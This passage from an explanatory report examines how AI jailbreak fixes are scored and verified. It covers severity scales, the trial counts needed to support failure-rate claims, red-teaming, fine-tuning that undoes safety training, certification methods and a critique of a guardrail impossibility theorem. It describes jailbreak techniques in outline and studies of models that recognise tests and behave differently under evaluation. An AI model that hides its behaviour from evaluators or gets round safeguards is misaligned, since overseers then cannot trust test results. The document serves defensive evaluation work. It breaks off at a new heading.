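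### Other scales, and who does the grading

Anthropic modelled CJS on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which produces the severity scores in the National Vulnerability Database. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea but warns that a CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that uses more context.

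CJS improves on CVSS by accounting for how easily an attacker can obtain and use the technique. But it leaves out what the jailbroken model is connected to, so a jailbreak of the hospital's assistant would get the same CJS level whatever the connector was allowed to do.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has been developing a broader alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and focuses first on AI agents. It was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and CISA. Resilient Cyber considers AIVSS the natural place for a jailbreak scale, though Resilient Cyber's writer is also a founding member of AIVSS.

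An older score from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN serves a different purpose from CJS. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, and the rest to how flexible the technique is and how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model tested therefore gets 4 points out of 10 from the first two factors alone, whatever it produces. The same jailbreak could be CJS-0 if attackers can already get those outputs elsewhere. 0DIN's score is more useful for judging how widespread a weakness is, while CJS helps in deciding whether a single release has made attackers more capable.

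Whichever scale they use, developers would often be grading their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. The rule against lowering a CJS level stops a company from arguing a total down afterwards, but the company can still score the axes low to begin with, and a zero for capability gain is enough to end the assessment. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, and he reports that even then the developers contest severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

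Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support CJS and want other developers to join. They propose that each developer publish its grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Later, a third-party clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long the repairs took. The clearinghouse could tell the hospital whether anyone besides the supplier considered a flaw "low severity".

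The clearinghouse would also address whether a report ever counts as known, a problem that comes before grading. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's company xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but researchers must first agree in writing not to disclose what they find. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable pays nothing and requires no such agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure that followed the ban.

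The scale itself has progressed more slowly. In late November 2026, Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and there was no public sign that another developer had adopted it.

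## How much testing does it take to say a flaw has been fixed?

Anthropic published its "over 99%" block rate for Fable 5 without the number of trials behind it. Even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. To say with 95% confidence that a flaw now appears less than 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure. For less than 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the grader catches every failure, and that no attacker is adapting to the defence. These assumptions often fail for language models. Rewording the request can also defeat a repair, and retraining the model can remove it.

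### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the hospital's supplier has tried to stop the assistant from listing medicines that appear nowhere in a patient's notes. Let *p* be the chance that a summary still contains such an entry. The chance that *n* independent summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

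(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit never reaches zero, however many trials the supplier runs, so ruling out a failure completely requires a mathematical guarantee rather than more trials.

The 95% means that an assistant that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 299 trials at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant fails less than 1% of the time, which also depends on how likely the repair was to work in the first place. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's lab, accounts for that starting belief and for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the hospital thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and considers using the worse version 100 times as bad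 as a needless delay. It should then go ahead only if a clean run is at least 100 times as likely at the 0.5% rate as at the 1% rate, which takes about 915 trials.

A letter that lists many flaws needs more trials for each one. If 50 flaws all still occurred 1% of the time, and the supplier ran 299 trials on each, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one flaw went undetected. To keep that chance below 5%, the supplier can divide the 5% by 50 and allow each flaw only a 0.1% chance of going undetected. This works even if the flaws are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

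| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for one flaw | Clean trials per flaw for 50 flaws | Total for 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 135 | 6,750 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 688 | 34,400 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 6,905 | 345,250 |

If the supplier sees one failure, it can still claim a failure rate under 1%, but only if it planned in advance to allow one failure and ran 473 trials. It can't discard the failed run and retest slightly altered builds until one passes. If ten successive builds each had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed 299 trials without a failure.

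Ontario's procurement agency tested AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, by sending every vendor the same two simulated recordings, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Of the 20 systems the agency approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed and 9 fabricated information. Two recordings were enough to find errors in all 20 systems, but even error-free results would not have shown that a system was reliable, because two clean trials only support a failure rate below 78% at 95% confidence.

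Vendors also generated the notes offline and signed an attestation that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. A system that gets a recording wrong half the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good note in five tries, so a vendor could have signed truthfully and still submitted an unrepresentative note. The consultant Will Falk objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that better systems have since replaced the ones Ontario tested. That may well be right, but the new systems would need their own trials.

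### A small failure rate in heavy use

If 1% of independent attempts get past a safeguard, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Errors also add up when nobody is attacking the system. If 1% of discharge summaries include an invented medicine, a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would have about 200 such summaries. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have about 20.

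The calculation for attackers assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers to each prompt from several models. There were no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while a few prompts produced a failure all three times. An attacker who finds one of those few can reuse or publish it, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of what that attacker can do.

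Other prompts fail only occasionally, so a short test misses them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a small open model on 313 harmful requests. Without a safety instruction, 36 requests produced at least one failure in the first five answers, and another 21 first failed in the next 20. With a basic safety instruction, those numbers fell to 4 and 2.

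In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from a small test. They estimated each query's probability of producing a bad answer, even if it had not yet produced one. Among the ten riskiest queries, they measured how quickly queries became rarer as the risk rose, and extrapolated from this to the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. Forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of their misuse cases.

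That is useful for deciding where to look next, but a factor of ten is the difference between 20 bad summaries a year and 200. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt.

### When 3,000 trials are worth fewer

Suppose the supplier makes its 3,000 test notes by varying the details of 120 real patients' notes to produce 25 versions of each. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the patient's other versions too, so each extra version adds less evidence than an independent trial would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per patient and ρ measures how alike their results are. With *m* = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1%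 to about 0.34%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, but any positive correlation makes a run with no failures more likely to happen by luck.

Published results often omit what a reader would need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had produced such a response. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

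The test cases also have to resemble the cases the assistant will meet. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were ordinary traffic, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They found at least one verified failure in 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients, but in only 13.5% of the notes from ten scenarios that one of the researchers wrote. Suppliers who write their own test cases could get a flattering result without intending to.

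Someone also has to decide whether each summary contains a failure. Fox and colleagues used AI models to propose errors in the notes and other AI reviewers to try to refute them. In a sample of 1,295 proposed errors, a reviewer with strict instructions upheld 9.3%. The same model, given the same evidence but lenient instructions, upheld 79.0%. Two clinicians checked blind samples and agreed with 32 of the 33 errors the strict panel had upheld. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in the samples to be real, so the strict standard probably missed many. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians may instead have agreed because people asked to check a flagged error tend to accept it.

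A grader that misses failures makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low. If it catches 80% of them, the supplier needs 373 clean trials instead of 299 to support a claim that the rate is under 1%. The supplier can estimate the grader's catch rate by planting invented medicines in some summaries and counting how many the grader finds, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

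An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, from a study in which doctors annotated 12,999 sentences. If errors fell independently, a 30-sentence summary at that rate would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but a hospital still can't interpret a supplier's "1.5%" without knowing whether it is a share of sentences or of summaries.

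### An opponent who adapts

Defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks have often failed against attackers who could adapt to them. The bound doesn't apply to such attackers, because it assumes the trials are drawn from the same source as future use, and an attacker chooses what to try next after seeing what failed.

Skilled testers can also adapt their prompts as they go. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer. Counting it as a hundred trials exaggerates the evidence. But a single campaign can provide strong evidence. Suppose a team succeeds 90% of the time against a flawed model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely to have come from the acceptable model. In Kaur's example, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to learn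 as much about whether a failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the team instead succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a flawed one.

These percentages are illustrative, and few developers publish real ones. To measure a team's success rate, someone has to give it a model known to have the flaw. A developer that has just repaired a model can use the previous version. If the testers can't find the flaw in the old version, their failure to find it in the new one is no evidence of a repair. If they find it only in the old version, that is some evidence, although a partly repaired model may still have the flaw in a form that is harder to find.

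### Repairs that miss close variants

When a supplier retrains a model on a reported failure, the model may learn to handle little beyond the wording that was reported. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that an unlearning patch can remove the visible behaviour but leave traces that show up when the prompt is paraphrased or after later training.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured the effect of wording on safety in 44 languages, using one main version of each harmful request and two paraphrases. The paraphrases got past every model more often than the main version did. They succeeded 11.2% of the time against Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, compared with 9.3% for the main version. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 0.3% and 0.2%. These differences are small on average, but where the two kinds of wording gave different results for Olmo, the main version was more successful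 over a third of the time. Testers therefore need to try several wordings, because no single one was reliably the worst case.

Rewording can also lower ordinary accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on multiple-choice questions when researchers reworded them. A supplier that had fixed a model's response to "list the discharge medicines" would also want to test other wordings a doctor might type, such as "meds on discharge?".

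A repair can also create failures. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model on 213 prescriptions before and after giving it drug information from package inserts. At first, the model's reviews of 42 prescriptions contained a hallucination, such as a wrong dose or an invented interaction. Afterwards 10 did, of which 9 were among the original 42 and one was new. Rerunning only the 42 known failures would have missed the new one.

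The study also shows that it can take far fewer trials to establish that a flaw has become less common than to establish that it is gone. The fall from 19.7% to 4.7% was much too large to be chance, since both versions reviewed the same prescriptions. Small improvements to an already low rate are harder to detect. Kaur calculates that if each version is given different prompts, detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 prompts per version.

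### Repairs that later training undoes

The hospital's supplier may well fine-tune its open-weight model, training it further on discharge summaries so that it picks up the house style. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They think most well-intentioned developers don't know this. Their measurements of the damage also varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so one before-and-after comparison may mislead.

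Very little fine-tuning can bring a fixed flaw back. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmful requests succeeded 60% to 86% of the time against two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. The researchers infer that the models kept what they learned in safety training, but fine-tuning stopped it from affecting their answers. A supplier should therefore be able to repair this damage easily if it tests for it after fine-tuning. As with any test that finds no failures, the strength of the restored 0% as evidence depends on the number of trials.

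A general quality check may not reveal that a fix has been lost. *SPQR* (2025) found that image generators fine-tuned for ordinary purposes kept producing good pictures while regaining abilities that developers had suppressed. Buyers of language models face a similar risk if they take a fine-tuned version from a public site. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety work. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that safety scores for published versions vary by benchmark, even within one model family, and recommends testing on several benchmarks.

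Changes outside the model can matter as much. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, 8% of the generated records contained a hallucination when the speech recogniser supplying the model's text had been adapted to the task, and 20% when it had not. A test result for the hospital's assistant applies to the whole build that was tested, so a new scanner for referral letters could invalidate it.

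### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because something in the test reveals that it is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Some models also write that they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the rate of such remarks by OpenAI's o3 rose from 2% to over 20% during training aimed at capabilities.

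Test results can be wrong in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that nothing in the simulation has consequences.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that a model misbehaved more when they removed its awareness of the test, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's remark that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. The evidence suggests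 that counting such remarks is a poor way to judge whether a test is valid. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing a safety claim when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises as tests than it does in realistic conditions. That comparison requires data from real use, so the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using a coding assistant, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The case study adds that it may be unavoidable that models recognise some high-stakes scenarios as tests, because they rarely meet such tasks in real use.

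Test recognition is less of a problem for the hospital. Discharge summaries are routine, so the supplier can run the assistant on copies of recent notes, through the same application, with nothing to mark them as a test. An invented medicine also looks more like an ordinary error than like behaviour that changes when the assistant recognises a test. Test recognition would be a more serious concern if the claim were that the assistant never tries to get around its permissions.

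### The hospital's medication entries

Invented medicines are a realistic worry. Allergy and medication errors were the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' census of scribes. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. The scribes worked from conversations and had no patient record, so their error rates don't apply to an assistant that reads written notes.

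Suppose the supplier tested 600 summaries before the repair and found an invented medicine in 12 of them, a rate of 2%. It would put the notes used for those 12 summaries into a regression suite, a fixed collection of past failures that it reruns on every new build. After the repair, none of the 12 new summaries contains an invented medicine, and the supplier wants to call the flaw fixed.

One clean rerun is weak evidence that a flaw has been fixed. The 12 cases are in the suite because they failed once, and some may fail only occasionally. If a set of notes triggers an invented medicine 10% of the time, an unrepaired assistant will pass a single rerun nine times out of ten. The supplier would need 29 clean reruns of that case to say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is now under 10%. It should also run the old build the same number of times to see how often each case failed before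 the repair. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar problem with refusals. For one small model, judging by a single answer gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts.

With enough reruns, the suite can support a claim that these 12 known failures have become rare in this build. It is also good at detecting when a later update has undone a repair, and one failure is enough to show that something is wrong. But it can't show how often the assistant will fail with next winter's patients, because the supplier chose cases the assistant had already failed and then adjusted it until it passed them. The suite also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, including any that the repair introduced.

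To claim a rate, the supplier needs notes that it did not use while making the repair. If it draws 3,000 patients at random from the wards that will use the assistant, generates one summary for each and finds no invented medicine, it can claim a rate under 0.1% for that build and those wards. At ten minutes a summary, checking them would take 500 hours. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours and support a claim of under 1%, which still allows up to 200 summaries a year with an invented medicine before doctors correct them.

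The hospital could spread the work out by having a pharmacist check 250 randomly chosen drafts a month, before the doctors edit them. After a year it would have 3,000 trials from real use, but if the supplier had released a new build every month, only the last 250 would apply to the current build.

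## Can the absence of a flaw be proved mathematically?

Testing can only put a limit on a failure rate, so a supplier that wants to say a failure never happens needs a proof. Researchers can prove such statements about small neural networks and, in a weaker form, about large image classifiers. The guarantees available for language models depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. A NIST scientist has published a theorem meant to show that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak, but its proof establishes much less. Suppliers have the best chance of proving claims about the ordinary code around the model.

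### How a verifier works

A formal verifier takes a neural network and a property. The property specifies a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet for every input in that region. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

A simple example is a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output *y*. The first unit computes max(0, *x*), the second computes max(0, −*x*), and *y* is their sum. The property to be proved is that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so a verifier that adds these ranges can show only that *y* is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It therefore splits the input range at zero. If *x* is zero or positive, the second unit is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x*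 is negative, the first unit is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, without running any tests.

Units like these, called ReLUs, are common in neural networks. Each can be on or off, so verifying a network with *n* of them may require checking up to 2^*n* cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but nobody knows a method that settles every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

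The worst case is not necessarily typical. Katz and colleagues built a tool, Reluplex, that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to and can often ignore many units. They used it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-warning system for drones. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Engineers could state this safety property precisely because the network's five inputs are physical quantities such as speed and course.

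### What the tools could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, some of which appear below. The sizes given are for the networks that people entered, and the tools did not necessarily succeed on the largest.

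| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The label stays the same throughout a box drawn around reworded versions of a sentence |
| Aircraft collision warning | 13,000 | The advice meets a safety rule over whole ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
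| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when an attacker alters anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. This success rate is little evidence of how well it would do on networks in general, because researchers designed the tasks for these tools and the competing teams voted on which to include in the main track.

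The vision transformers are closest in design to a language model. Their creators cut them down to two or three layers to make verification practical. An 8-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times larger.

Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. One entrant supplied six image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. The most accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 85% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that tiny pixel changes would not alter the answer. Another classifier got 84% right, with proofs for 66%. When the permitted changes were four times larger, the figures for the same design fell to 57% and 35%.

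Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN gave only one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result near a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A hospital that is told a system has been formally verified should ask for such a proof, because otherwise it has to trust the verifier.

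Researchers have applied this method to text using the two sentence classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated reworded versions of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Ladner and colleagues raise the possibility of using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, as the hospital's safeguard classifier does. But the proof covers only points inside the box, and a new wording of the request may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

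Proving the absence of a flaw in the assistant itself would be difficult because the assistant is large and because someone would have to define the region "all the notes that next winter's patients might have" and the condition "a good summary" in mathematical terms.

### Guarantees from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem of size by treating the network as a black box. They make many copies of an image and add random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The classifier labels each copy, and the method returns the most common label. Let *p*A be the probability of that label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer cannot change as long as the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than

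*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The attacker's total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A total of 0.64 would let the attacker change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each. The guarantee covers every pattern of changes below that limit, including patterns nobody has thought of.

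It works because changing the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies to a position that still overlaps heavily with the old one. In this example, if the attacker changes the image by 0.32, half the limit, at least 74% of the noisy copies must still get the original label, however the classifier behaves. At the full limit of 0.64, this minimum falls to 50%, and the majority may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only σ and the two probabilities can guarantee a larger limit.

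Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The guarantee therefore comes with a confidence level, as a clean test does. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that *p*A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37 for σ = 0.5. A larger sample in which every copy got the same label would give a larger radius, but still a finite one.

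On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images. On 49% of images, it was both right and guaranteed to give the same answer after any change within that radius. At a radius of 3, that share was 12%. The formula guarantees only that the label is stable, so a classifier that mistakes a bus for a tree can have a valid certificate for "tree".

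Pixel changes are a poor analogy for what goes wrong in a language model. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is no equivalent small change to a word. Deleting "no" from "no known allergies" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A jailbreak that presents a request as fiction can differ from the original request in nearly every word. When the hospital's assistant omits an allergy because the notes are long, nobody has altered the input, so a guarantee of stability would only ensure that it kept omitting the allergy.

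### Attempts to certify language models

Some researchers have nevertheless adapted smoothing to text. A method called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers amount to a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states the method's certificate, which applies when an attacker has added a string of text to a harmful request. The certificate assumes that the attack always fails once *k* or more characters of the added string have changed.

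From that assumption, one can calculate the chance α that a randomly altered copy does not cause a jailbreak. If α is 0.8 and the method uses ten copies, at least half of them will be harmless 99.4% of the time. If α is only 0.4, this happens just 37% of the time, and adding more copies lowers the probability further. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the assumption about the attack is. Attacks made of strange character strings may well stop working when a few characters change, but a persuasive story can remain readable with typing errors.

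*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In experiments with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping straight to zero. The paper therefore replaces "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". This makes the certificate more realistic, but someone has to estimate ε from known attacks, and a new attack may be harder to disrupt.

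*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) accepts that Gaussian noise does not work for text, so it randomly removes parts of the prompt instead. It keeps the application's instructions fixed and assumes the attack is only in the user's query. In the hospital, an attack could also arrive in a referral letter that the application retrieves, so the method would have to treat retrieved text as suspect too.

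*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. It also presents a defence that needs no access to the model's weights, so a supplier that built its assistant on a hosted model could use it. The paper reports success against attacks that adapt to the defence. This is useful evidence, but it is a test result and covers only the attacks that the researchers tried.

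These methods are designed for jailbreaks, where the only question for each copy is whether the model gave a harmful answer. Applying them to the assistant's main job would be risky, because random changes to a patient's notes could turn "5 mg" into "8 mg", and random deletions could remove the allergy that the summary should mention.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, makes the broadest claim about what nobody can guarantee. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends a famous theorem in logic to AI guardrails. After IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026, NIST presented it as proof that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

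Vassilev uses "guardrails" to mean policies, technical controls and monitoring of any kind, from cleaning the training data to filtering prompts and restricting the model's tools. He represents them all mathematically as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which is about the length of computer programs. The argument in the preprint has five steps:

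1. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*. The program then prints that *x*.
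4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to store. If the fixed code takes 100,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 100,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program much shorter than *n* bits would print *x*, so the statement that the checker had accepted would be false. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never accept this one, for any *x*.

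Chaitin's argument is sound, but the conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. The checker cannot prove that no short program prints a given prompt. A filter does not need that proof to block a request for bomb-making instructions, because whether a prompt is harmful does not depend on the shortest program that prints it.

A filter can also block every prompt it has not recognised as safe, without proving that the prompt is harmful. In the extreme case, a rule that blocks every prompt is finite and stops every attack. Such a system is useless, but it is a counterexample to the claim as stated. A correct theorem would need a condition on how many legitimate requests the system must still answer, and Vassilev's has none.

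The third step is also a problem because the program can search through the unacceptable prompts only if it can identify them, which is close to what a perfect filter would do. The argument would still work if the program searched through all possible prompts instead, but it would no longer be about harmful ones.

The conclusion may still be right for any assistant that accepts free text and remains useful. The evidence for it is the record of jailbreaks against systems that developers had worked hard to protect. That record is also enough reason to follow the advice NIST draws from the theorem, which is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails in response, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

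The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a firmer result for a narrower task, in which a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI agent and decides which may run. The gatekeeper approves a program only if its rulebook provides a checkable certificate that the program is safe. One can then write a program that searches for its own certificate and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A rulebook that is never wrong can't certify this program, because the certificate would make it unsafe. The program therefore searches forever, does no harm, and is never approved. The gatekeeper wrongly rejects a harmless program, which is usually acceptable, but it doesn't have to approve a harmful one.

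### What a supplier could still promise

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it means only that a bypass exists. An attacker might find it quickly, or never. Vassilev notes that the proof gives no method for finding one, and suggests making the search require more resources than attackers have. Testers have to determine whether a developer has achieved that, and the answer will change as attackers get better tools.

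The theorem also does not affect a claim about a finite, dated list. If the list contains 500 exact jailbreak prompts, the supplier can write a filter that compares each incoming prompt with all 500 and blocks any match. It can then prove that none of them will ever reach the model. By itself this guarantee gives very little protection, because changing one word in a prompt gets it past the filter. If an entry instead describes a technique, such as "presents the request as fiction", it covers an enormous number of prompts, and the supplier must again estimate a failure rate.

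Real models accept a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, somebody could check every prompt and store the verdicts in a table, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of just 1,000 tokens. Vassilev points out that no organisation could test them all, and also claims that the theorem itself holds for limited inputs.

The proof of that claim has a gap. If short programs can print every unacceptable prompt, the statement in step 1 is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as a success for the theorem because the checker can't prove the statement. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't prove, and a checker should fail to prove a false one. With limited inputs, the real obstacle is the amount of computation that checking takes.

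Pérez-Acle proves how much computing time a gatekeeper can need to judge programs correctly. If each program may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can always get the right answer by running the program in isolation for *T* steps. No method that is always right can be much faster on every program, because somebody can write a program that runs the method on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

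Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching 128 steps missed none. A program written to deceive the gatekeeper can still pass by behaving safely for 128 steps and unsafely after that.

### Proofs about the code around a model

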